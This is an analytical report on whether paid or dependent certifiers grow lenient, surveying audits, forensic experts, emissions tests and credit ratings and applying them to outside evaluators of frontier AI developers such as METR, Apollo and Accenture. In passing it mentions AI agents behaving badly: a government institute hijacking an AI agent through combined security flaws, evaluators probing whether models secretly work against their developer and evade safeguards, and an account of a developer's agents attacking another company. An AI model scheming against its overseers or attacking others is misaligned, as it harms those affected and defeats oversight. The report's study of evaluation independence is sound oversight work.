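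The finding that payment alone did no harm needs more support before anyone relies on it. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2015) analysed nearly 17,000 real supplier audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the audited supplier paid. However, payment was not randomly assigned, and suppliers that paid may also have had a say in choosing the auditor.

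### Bias among experts with no rival to fear

In US courts, the prosecution and the defence may each hire a psychologist to assess how dangerous an offender is. If each expert's assessment favours the side that hired them, this may be because lawyers choose experts who already lean their way. *Predicting Sexual Crime*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment that the psychologist Daniel Murrie designed to rule out this explanation. He recruited practising forensic experts by offering them free training, and assigned each expert to a side himself instead of letting lawyers choose.

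Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same case files. Each expert met a real lawyer and scored four offenders for risk, believing that the work was a genuine consultation for either the prosecution or the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. The largest gap between the two groups' average scores for an offender was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores followed a normal distribution, the average prosecution expert would have scored that offender higher than about 80% of the defence experts did.

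The experts used two scoring instruments. The PCL-R measures psychopathy and requires judgements such as whether a person is glib or superficially charming. The Static-99R relies mostly on recorded facts such as age and previous convictions. The bias was stronger on the PCL-R, according to Palo Alto University's *What should forensic psychologists know about PCL-R training*. On the Static-99R, the difference was statistically significant for only one of the four offenders, according to RSOL Wisconsin's blog post about the study, *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013).

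Experts using a structured instrument still choose how to present the score. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues' survey of 109 experts. Those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour ways of reporting that conveyed the lowest possible risk. Unlike the experiment, the survey cannot rule out that lawyers had hired experts who already preferred those methods.

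Murrie's experts were not competing with rivals who offered milder scores and, as far as they knew, were doing ordinary professional work. Their bias therefore resembles capture more than leniency competition. It appeared even though the experts had no long relationship with the side that supposedly hired them. But courts make the two sides explicit, which may strengthen the effect, whereas an AI evaluator has no opposing expert. Staff who became evaluators because they worry about AI might also lean towards harsher assessments.

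Some of Murrie's experts showed no bias, but professionals' confidence in their own integrity may not reliably show which of them are biased. Sunita Sah, who studies conflicts of interest at Cornell University, discussed this at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). She argued that a strong sense of professionalism may protect people from deliberate corruption but not from unconscious bias. It can even make them more willing to accept a conflict of interest, because they trust themselves to resist it. Sah also doubted that disclosing the conflict helps much, because readers do not know how much to discount the advice.

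### Back-checks and random assignment for AI evaluators

In Gujarat, a back-checker could use the same equipment and standard procedure as the auditor and compare both readings with a numerical limit. An AI evaluation would be easier to back-check in one respect, because a developer can keep an identical copy of the model available for a second test, while a plant's emissions vary from day to day.

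Evaluators have no standard procedure for finding everything a model can do, so if a back-checker finds a dangerous ability that Orr missed, Orr may have been lenient, short of time or unlucky. Back-checks would be most informative for tests with fixed instructions and automatic scoring, but these are probably also the tests that an evaluator's bias can affect least, judging by the forensic experiment.

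Telling leniency from bad luck takes many comparisons. Duflo and colleagues had about 13,000 readings from a few dozen audit firms, enough to reveal a suspicious cluster just below the limit. An AI evaluator that assessed ten models a year would face only two back-checks a year at Gujarat's rate of 20%. A regulator could check every evaluation instead, but each check would cost far more than in Gujarat. The flat fee for a whole pollution audit there was about $900. A second AI evaluation might occupy scarce specialists for days or weeks, and the developer would have to grant access again.

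Random assignment would also be less effective than it was among Gujarat's hundreds of plants. With so few developers, an evaluator would probably be assigned to the same one again soon, and might want its goodwill for other work, such as research that requires early access to models. Random assignment also requires evaluators to be interchangeable, and a team of biologists can't do the work of a team of computer security experts.

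For complex audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning the same auditor for more than a year, so that it does not have to start afresh each time. This would suit AI evaluation, because learning how a developer's systems work takes time. But it would also give the evaluator's staff longer to develop the sense of obligation that made auditors lenient in Pensamiento and Valdés's experiment.

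## Field studies of markets where certifiers compete

The Gujarat trial changed who chose the auditor, but it did not vary how many rivals each auditor had. Economists have studied the effect of competition in markets where the number of certifiers differs from place to place or grows over time. Because these differences were not random, they have to rule out other reasons why results might be more favourable where certifiers face more competition.

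### Emissions tests in New York

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests that 11,423 licensed stations in New York State carried out from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations could not compete by charging less. Most stations also repaired cars, and they could earn far more from a regular customer's repairs than from the tests. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year.

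For each station, Bennett and colleagues counted the other stations within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. They then compared pass rates, controlling for each car's make, model, age and mileage, the year and the neighbourhood. Each extra station nearby was associated with a pass rate 0.09 percentage points higher. Since 93% of cars passed, that is about one in every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed. The first nearby rival seems to have the largest effect, roughly three times the average. They estimate that at least 39,000 cars passed over the four years that would have failed if no station had had a rival nearby.

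This happened under a licensing system with real penalties. In 2010 the state audited stations nearly 7,000 times, sometimes undercover, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

Competition between stations apparently mattered most where the test was easiest to manipulate, which helps to show how stations cheated. Cars built since 1996 monitor their own emissions systems, and the inspector reads the results from the car's computer. A mechanic can erase a stored fault before the test, but this also resets the computer's self-checks, and a car with too many unfinished checks fails. The rules allowed two unfinished checks for cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and only one for later cars, so erasing faults was easier to get away with on the older cars. Each additional nearby rival was associated with a pass rate 0.25 percentage points higher among the older cars, but rivals made almost no difference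 among the newer ones. Part of this contrast may arise because older cars fail more often, which leaves more failures to prevent.

Bennett and colleagues also looked at 442 stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a university. These stations had no customers to lose, so nearby stations should not have affected their results. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of neighbours, which Bennett and colleagues take as evidence that competition explains the rise at stations open to the public. But the estimates imply that pass rates at these stations fell by about 0.8 points for each neighbour, a much larger change than the rise at stations open to the public. Competition can't explain that fall, so something else about crowded areas probably affects test results too. Bennett and colleagues say their results do not definitively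 show causation.

The paper concludes that new stations led the "race to the bottom", because their pass rates rose about four times as steeply with the number of rivals as those of established stations. However, with no rivals nearby, a new station's pass rate was almost one percentage point lower than an established station's. By the paper's own figures, a new station would need five rivals within two blocks to become more lenient than an established one, and the average was 1.6. Most new stations were therefore probably no more lenient than established ones.

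### Bond ratings as a third agency grew

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated credit ratings for most of the twentieth century. Then a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of bond ratings in the median industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) tested whether the two older agencies' ratings changed more in industries where Fitch gained more market share between 1995 and 2006.

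Becker and Milbourn found that the older agencies' ratings became more favourable as Fitch's share of ratings grew. When Fitch's share in an industry was 14 percentage points higher, about one firm in five had a rating one step higher from the older agencies, such as A instead of A−. The estimate fell to one in nine when the researchers compared each firm with itself over time and controlled for its finances. For individual bonds, it was about one in 17.

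The ratings also became less informative. Where Fitch's share was about 13%, firms that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. Where Fitch's share was about 31%, they were only 2.2 times as likely. The drop is large, but the sample had just 186 defaults, 40 of them among investment-grade firms.

Shopping is an unlikely explanation, because Moody's and S&P rate almost every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States and publish the rating even if the issuer refuses to pay. An issuer can therefore add a Fitch rating but cannot hide the other two. Becker and Milbourn instead suggest that the older agencies had less future income to protect once Fitch was taking business from them, which is close to the reasoning in Strausz's model. Ratings rose most for heavily indebted firms, which have the most to gain from a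 good rating, so the older agencies seem to have moved towards what clients wanted.

The main doubt is whether Fitch happened to grow in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. Becker and Milbourn found that its growth was unrelated to an industry's borrowing or profitability. They also repeated the analysis using only the growth predicted from Fitch's position in 1995. The estimated effect was larger but varied so much between versions of the analysis that they advised against relying on its size. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the same market, controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. The study most often cited as evidence that competition lowers standards is therefore contested.

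The evidence from government credit ratings is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, reports that ratings from S&P and Moody's were higher after Fitch gained market share. They were lower after gains by DBRS, a smaller agency that seems to have been relatively lenient. If established agencies simply copied their most lenient rival, their ratings should have risen as DBRS grew.

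### Rivals that were strict or answered to investors

In 2002, Raymond McDaniel of Moody's told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that new rating agencies had historically tried to attract issuers by offering higher ratings. Moody's had an interest in discouraging new rivals. *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market* (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2012) describes a case where the opposite happened.

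A.M. Best dominated ratings of US insurers' ability to pay claims for decades. S&P entered the market in the late 1980s and went from fully rating only 25 property and liability insurers in 1992 to more than 250 by the end of the 1990s. Doherty and colleagues used public financial data to estimate each insurer's chance of becoming insolvent within a year, then compared the two agencies' standards. S&P required greater financial strength than A.M. Best did for a similar rating.

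Insurers still paid for S&P's ratings because A.M. Best put companies of differing strength into the same broad grade. An insurer near the top of its grade looked no better than one near the bottom, so it could gain by meeting S&P's stricter standard. Doherty and colleagues found that the insurers that bought a second rating were stronger than average for their grade. S&P was therefore rating a different set of companies, which complicates the comparison between the two agencies. Doherty and colleagues corrected for this with a statistical model of which insurers seek a second rating, so their result depends partly on that model being right.

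S&P was entering the insurance market with strict ratings in some of the same years when, according to Becker and Milbourn, its corporate bond ratings were becoming softer. A reputation for strictness helped S&P with strong insurers that wanted to stand out, while in corporate bonds S&P was defending an established business against a new rival.

A new certifier can be stricter than an existing one even if the existing one was not careless. An assessor that depends on fees from the industry can also be stricter than a public authority. Basten and Kartasheva (2025), in *Who monitors climate risk of financial institutions?*, found that A.M. Best judged insurers' exposure to natural catastrophes more strictly than US insurance regulators' capital rules did.

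A rival can also improve an incumbent's work without competing for its clients. Egan-Jones is a small rating agency paid by investors instead of issuers. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?* (Xia, 2014) compared S&P's ratings of each firm before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. Once Egan-Jones covered a firm, S&P's ratings responded more to changes in the firm's credit risk. According to the CFA Institute's summary of the study (2014), the market also reacted more strongly to S&P's rating changes.

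An issuer cannot reward Egan-Jones for leniency by hiring it, or easily punish it for strictness. Investors can compare its ratings with S&P's, so they work somewhat like the back-checks in Gujarat. The rated firms may have changed too. Li (2025), in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure*, found that managers voluntarily disclosed more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their firm, which could have made S&P's task easier. However, Egan-Jones chose which firms to cover, and it may have chosen those where risk was already attracting attention.

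### Large clients and complex products

The closest financial parallel to AI evaluation is probably the rating of structured products. These mortgage-based securities divide the income from pooled loans into slices, called tranches, which differ in how soon they suffer losses. Frenkel blamed their inflated ratings on the small number of issuers.

Efing and Hau reported in 2015 that rating agencies gave better ratings to the structured products of issuers that brought them more business. They controlled for differences in credit quality, but large issuers might have had strengths that the data did not capture. Findings by He, Qian and Strahan in 2012 make that less likely. In the boom years of 2004 to 2006, investors demanded higher yields on mortgage securities from large issuers than on similar securities with the same rating from small ones. The large issuers' securities later fell more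 in price than the small issuers' did. Investors had apparently suspected that large issuers' ratings were too generous, although they still bought the securities.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang studied a more complex product in 2013, the collateralised debt obligation (CDO), which is often built from tranches of other structured products. CDO tranches with the top rating from both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than tranches with a single top rating. They should have been safer if agencies were honest and issuers merely shopped among them. The agencies also adjusted ratings upwards, beyond what their own models supported, when a rival's assumptions were more lenient. Deals with two ratings may have differed in other ways, but the adjustments suggest that agencies were responding directly to each other.

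Baghai and Becker (2020) examined what a credit rating agency does after it loses clients. In 2011, S&P made a procedural mistake in rating securities backed by commercial mortgages, and issuers largely stopped hiring it for these deals. Several agencies usually rate the same security, so Baghai and Becker could compare S&P's standards with those of its rivals. S&P became more lenient relative to its rivals and then won back part of the business. The study covers one company in one market, and issuers might have returned for other reasons. But among these studies, it comes closest to showing that an assessor regained clients by lowering its standards.

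The problem outlasted the financial crisis. *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* covers a period when the established agencies had very poor reputations and new ones were entering structured finance. The new agencies gave higher ratings than the established ones, rather than winning business by being more trustworthy. The study also reports "suggestive evidence" that the established agencies became more generous in product types where the new ones gained market share, and it finds that the established agencies' ratings rose with ratings shopping by issuers.

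Ratings in private credit, where investment funds lend directly to companies, have raised similar suspicions. After the US car lender Tricolor collapsed, Alternative Credit Investor's *Insurers and private credit* (2025) reported worries that ratings in this market might be "systemically inflated". But one rating agency, KBRA, had warned of a possible downgrade before Tricolor failed, so the case is weak evidence of leniency.

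Some favourable ratings have little to do with competition. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou found in 2017 that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than its competitors did to companies in which Moody's two largest shareholders had invested. This is a form of capture, and it shows that an assessor may favour a company because of who owns the assessor, even when the company has no special power as a client.

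### Why the results differ

A driver gains nothing from a strict inspection because the certificate shows only that the car passed, and the state accepts it from any licensed station. A strong insurer can gain from a strict rating because insurance brokers and corporate customers look at the grade. Brokers often refuse to recommend an insurer that A.M. Best rates below A−. Strictness can therefore attract clients when assessors give grades that readers compare and stronger clients want to stand out. If AI evaluators issued only a pass that every regulator had to accept, the developer of a safer model would have little reason to pay for a harder test.

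How quickly errors come to light also matters. Many corporate bonds receive their first rating ten or even twenty years before they mature, so an agency can profit from leniency long before anyone can be sure of it. Becker and Milbourn contrast this with stock analysts, who make short-term predictions and whose income comes indirectly from the investors who use their advice. Hong and Kacperczyk found in 2010 that competition had positive effects among analysts. Analysts differ from rating agencies both in who pays them and in how soon readers can check their work, and either difference could explain the contrast.

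Who pays an assessor does not seem to be enough to determine how strict it is. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones with three agencies that issuers pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. This does not contradict Xia's result, because Egan-Jones may have made S&P more careful by giving investors another opinion that issuers could not suppress, even if its own ratings were worse.

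Clients also differ in how much they want a favourable result and how readily they will switch certifiers to get one. In New York, competition had no clear effect on pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely than others to switch stations. Bond issuers with more debt benefited more from Fitch's growth.

Rules about which results count can make a lenient assessor more valuable. Before July 2005, a major Lehman Brothers bond index classified each bond by the lower of its Moody's and S&P ratings, so a bond that one agency rated investment grade and the other rated junk counted as junk. Lehman then began using the middle of three ratings, including Fitch's, so a favourable rating from Fitch could get such a bond classified as investment grade.

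### How closely these markets resemble AI evaluation

The table compares the main markets on the five conditions for competition through leniency. Some entries are judgements based on how each market works, because few of the studies measured every condition.

| Condition | New York emissions tests | Corporate bond ratings | Structured product ratings | Insurer ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The client chooses its assessor | Yes | Partly, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all bonds | Yes | Yes, when buying a second rating |
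| A favourable result is valuable | Yes, the driver needs a pass | Yes, it lowers borrowing costs | Yes, it makes the product easier to sell | Yes, and more so if the rating is strict |
| Assessors differ in strictness | Yes | Slightly | Yes | Yes, S&P was stricter |
| The client can predict who will be easier | Partly, from earlier tests | Yes, from published ratings | Yes, from earlier deals | Yes, from published ratings |
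| Readers cannot tell leniency from strictness | The state must audit to find out | Partly, because defaults take years | Partly, though some investors were suspicious | Less true, because buyers compare ratings |

AI evaluation resembles emissions testing in that the client usually chooses the assessor, and the resemblance would be closer if the law required a pass. But New York inspectors connect to a standard computer in the car, while an AI evaluator may have to design the test itself. Competition in New York had the strongest effect where inspectors had more room to manipulate the result, so the small average effect there is weak evidence that competition would have little effect on AI evaluators.

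Rating agencies can rate a public company's bonds without its cooperation because the company publishes enough financial information. But Becker and Milbourn note that issuers of structured products can prevent an unwanted rating by withholding information. An AI developer can similarly refuse to give evaluators more access than customers get. An uninvited evaluator can then test a released model through the public service, but usually can't test a model before release or with its safeguards removed.

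Insurer ratings are the most encouraging comparison. An AI developer with unusually good safeguards might want a strict evaluator to confirm them, just as the stronger insurers wanted a rating from S&P. But customers would have to understand and value a stricter evaluation. S&P also entered that market with an established name, whereas a new AI evaluator would have to stay in business long enough to build a reputation.

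No field study covers a market with as few buyers as frontier AI has. Losing one customer by being strict would barely affect a New York inspection station's revenue, and structured finance had more issuers than there are leading AI developers. The assessors in these studies also had much older methods than AI evaluators do. Rating agencies had graded bonds for most of a century before Fitch expanded, while AI evaluators are still working out how to measure many of the abilities they test for.

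## The market for frontier AI evaluation: buyers, sellers and money

About seven US companies would plausibly meet the top threshold in the FRONTIER Act, US legislation on frontier AI. The threshold is more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years. The count is an estimate because companies do not report AI development spending in a way that matches the test.

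Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have revenue many times higher than the threshold. Each also trains its own large models, so each can be expected to spend an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic are smaller but exist mainly to build such models, and both almost certainly pass. The seventh is xAI, if the revenue of its parent company, SpaceX, counts. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance may be large enough too, but a US law might not reach them. As a rough check, METR listed eight companies with published frontier safety policies in February 2025, which were the seven US companies above and G42, from the United Arab Emirates.

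Fewer companies have let outsiders look closely at their work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further and let in embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee.

These developers often return to the same evaluators. Between October 2025 and early November 2026, METR's list of updates included seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's models and safety work, and three of OpenAI's. In Frenkel's model, a certifier is tempted to build a reputation for leniency when it has a few clients who keep coming back. However, METR doesn't charge developers, so the usual motive, winning the next fee, does not apply to it.

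### Evaluators that refuse developers' money

METR is a nonprofit funded mainly by donations. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, The Pew Charitable Trusts and UK AISI. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers.

In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The figures are not directly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. But even spread over four years, $71 million would be almost $18 million a year, so METR could keep going without any one developer's approval.

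METR refuses fees, but its independence is still disputed. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have pointed to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, founded the auditing institute AVERI, which has a similar policy. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives. When asked whether Google DeepMind had paid for an audit, Brundage replied that AVERI had taken no compensation. AVERI does accept credits for using models from six developers, including Amazon, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

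Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, and Transluce, which examines models and other people's tests of them, are also small organisations. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) says that evaluators of this kind are mostly nonprofits. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, is one such nonprofit. Nonprofits can still charge developers, so an evaluator's legal form is a poor guide to how much it depends on them.

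Irregular tests models' hacking abilities and security, and Vals AI measures how well models do professional work. Both are private companies that must earn money from customers or raise it from investors, and they cannot rely on donors to replace a lost client.

Taxpayers fund government institutes such as UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so these institutes have no fees to lose. Both still need developers' cooperation to test unreleased models, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with them as voluntary.

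The same post also describes a developer welcoming bad news. CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. By combining them with a method for hijacking the agent, CAISI could take control in about half of its attempts, and OpenAI published the result. Developers have good reason to want strict testing for flaws they can repair. They would be much less likely to welcome a finding that a model is too dangerous to release, so this example is weak evidence of how they would treat an evaluator that reached that conclusion.

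### Accenture's two roles

Accenture is a much larger seller than any of these. The consulting company reports about 799,000 staff and annual revenue of about $70 billion. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026), Anthropic announced that Accenture would test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. Faculty, an AI company that Accenture had acquired, leads the work and had already tested models for other leading developers.

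Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, but says that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. This is planned investment, not a fee, and some of Anthropic's money may go elsewhere. An investment of $1 billion over five years averages $200 million a year, nearly three times METR's $71 million in commitments but only about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue.

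Anthropic therefore couldn't ruin Accenture by taking the evaluation work away, but it might still have influence through the companies' other business together. In December 2025, they formed a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Accenture also agreed to give tens of thousands of its developers Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and to develop products with Anthropic for banks, hospitals and other regulated organisations. A finding by Faculty that Claude was dangerous could damage products that Accenture sells to its clients.

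On the day of the September announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times, the letter's minimum conditions are that frontier developers do not own or govern the evaluator, that the evaluator has no other significant business with them, and that it accepts no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

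Accenture appears to fail the letter's second condition, unless "significant" means significant relative to its total revenue. Anthropic published its own standard four weeks later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture can pass that test because it is so large. The letter's condition is better here, since a company can have a lot to gain from a client's success without needing the client to survive.

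Accenture's size could also make it more honest because, by Strausz's reasoning, it has far more future income to lose in a scandal than a small nonprofit does. But this discourages leniency only if somebody is likely to discover it and Accenture's clients in banking or healthcare would care.

The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the agreement is not exclusive. Accenture can evaluate other developers' models, and Anthropic can bring in more evaluators.

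### Anthropic's three levels of evaluator

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started work inside the company. It also described three levels of outside evaluator, which differ in what they may see and publish. The table is based on NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and, for METR's redaction terms, Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

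| Level | Access | Publication | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve the report | Part of the approval |
| Second | More information | The evaluator needs no approval | Anthropic can require them, and the evaluator can challenge them publicly |
| Third | Close to an employee's | The evaluator needs no approval, and Anthropic has no veto | Anthropic can require them in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and the evaluator can say publicly whether they were justified |

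METR is the only evaluator at the third level. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's risk assessment teams. Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. METR can say that it objects to a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

The six evaluators still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for its rivals, although it will generally try to share architectural details when an assessment really needs them. The six also work separately from METR's other staff, who cannot see the six's work even when collaborating with Anthropic on something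 else.

SecureBio is at the first level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Caution is reasonable because a careless report on biological weapons could help someone make one. But SecureBio is also assessing a company that will soon decide whether to move it up a level.

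The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work and establish a relationship with the company. New evaluators have no track record and probably need the work most, so they are least able to resist requests for softer wording during the period when Anthropic has the most control over their reports.

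So far, Accenture has less access and less freedom to publish than METR. Anthropic describes its partnerships other than METR's as at an early stage, with more limited rights. If Anthropic had only wanted the most pliable evaluator, it would have had little reason to give the widest access to METR, which takes no fee and which it cannot stop from publishing. However, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly promised in September that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and choosing an evaluator with a weaker reputation would have done less to show that he meant it.

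### What OpenAI has contracted

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised embedded evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it will assess | Terms |
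|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | A team of six for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, known as reinforcement learning | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for misbehaviour after training | About six weeks, with no public results about models that only OpenAI uses |
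| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Evaluators' access to OpenAI differs a good deal from METR's access to Anthropic. OpenAI chooses which of its employees Apollo may speak to. If someone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff might discuss problems that nobody has told an evaluator about.

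Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluator's team. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property.

Apollo's publication terms are stronger. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. These rules make it hard for OpenAI to suppress a conclusion Apollo has already reached. They do less to help Apollo find problems, and that limitation matters more if leniency usually comes from narrow scope rather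 than false statements.

OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The programme may well grow, as Transluce and OpenAI already plan a second assessment with broader access in early 2027.

Goodfire's role is the hardest to reconcile with independence. It will help OpenAI debug its models, and a company that helps improve a model is poorly placed to judge it, like an accountant auditing books he kept himself. Its main readers are also OpenAI's researchers. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests, however, that Goodfire does not badly need OpenAI's money.

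The four evaluators have different jobs, so OpenAI isn't choosing among rival answers to the same question, and the evaluators have little opportunity to compete on leniency. For the same reason, outsiders cannot check one evaluator's finding against another's.

### Access as a form of payment

An evaluator that takes no fee still benefits from early access to a model, which lets its researchers study abilities that nobody outside the developer has seen. The results can build the evaluator's reputation, help it recruit and give donors a reason to support it. A developer can offer more of this access or take it away, just as a client can with paid work.

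Free use of models is the form of support closest to money. Developers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, and a long test can use many. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no compensation for its assessments but receives access and tokens from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tokens for testing a company's own model hardly benefit METR, since it would not otherwise need them. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, which saves it money. AVERI's credits come from six developers, which at least makes it less dependent on any one of them.

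METR's report on its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gives unusually direct evidence of how relying on developers for access can influence an evaluator. The agreements did not let the companies approve the public report. Even so, METR says that its work relies on strong relationships with developers, and that this affected the pilot's design and some of its own judgements. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor especially relevant to its main assessment.

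Leaving out a weak claim is ordinary good practice, but the other choices disadvantaged readers. Businesses and governments choosing between developers would want the comparisons that METR avoided.

METR also allowed any company to withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left after seeing a draft. A developer with that option can do something close to evaluation shopping with only one evaluator, by undergoing the assessment and appearing in the report only if the result is acceptable.

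METR stands by its conclusions, and it described these compromises itself, which an evaluator trying to please its clients would be unlikely to do. The pilot is evidence of pressure towards capture rather than of competition, since no rival was waiting to replace METR by offering a milder report. It also shows that a ban on developers' fees would solve only part of the problem. The open letter's condition about rewards that depend on findings could in principle cover access, but a developer that disliked a report could give another reason for not inviting the evaluator back.

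### How much power the buyers have

The worst case for an evaluator is losing its only access to unreleased models. METR tested two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek after their release, without the company's involvement, but it could not have examined a training run's internal records that way. Anthropic and OpenAI account for so much of METR's recent work on individual developers that losing either would remove a large part of what it studies, even if every donor stayed.

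Developers may also reduce the number of clients each evaluator can have. The Indian Express reports that one measure under discussion, meant to protect trade secrets, would prevent evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If the rule applied to the whole organisation and not only to the staff involved, a small evaluator might have to depend on one developer, and so have more reason to be lenient. In the simple calculation from the economic models, being lenient pays an evaluator with one client if the chance of exposure is below 30%, but pays an evaluator with two equal clients only if that chance is below 15%.

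OpenAI's November agreements suggest that even well-funded evaluators accept less than they ask for. METR proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour but signed an agreement whose scope, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, was less expansive. METR may have reasoned that a narrow assessment was better than none, and the public may well benefit from it. But as long as evaluators reason this way, developers can offer narrow terms with little fear of refusal.

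METR's terms with AI developers have improved a great deal since 2025. That year, it reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) before the model's release. Under their agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post about the review, which appeared that October (METR 2025). By the spring of 2026, METR could publish its report on four developers without their approval, though the developers could still withdraw. By October 2026, METR had close to an employee's access at Anthropic, and Anthropic had no veto over its findings.

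The last of these steps followed a short, intense negotiation. The Indian Express reports that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic's position seemed to have shifted by 8 October. Anthropic disputes that this account describes all of its discussions. On 14 October, METR published its own proposals, which included private interviews with staff and timely publication. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

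METR's money probably helped, because an evaluator that can pay its staff without a contract can wait for a better one. Its bargaining power also came from events outside its control. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, developers came under pressure to show that someone else was checking their work. In September, several signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which they publicly pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Only a few organisations could credibly do that work. If attention moves elsewhere, evaluators may find it harder to keep these terms.

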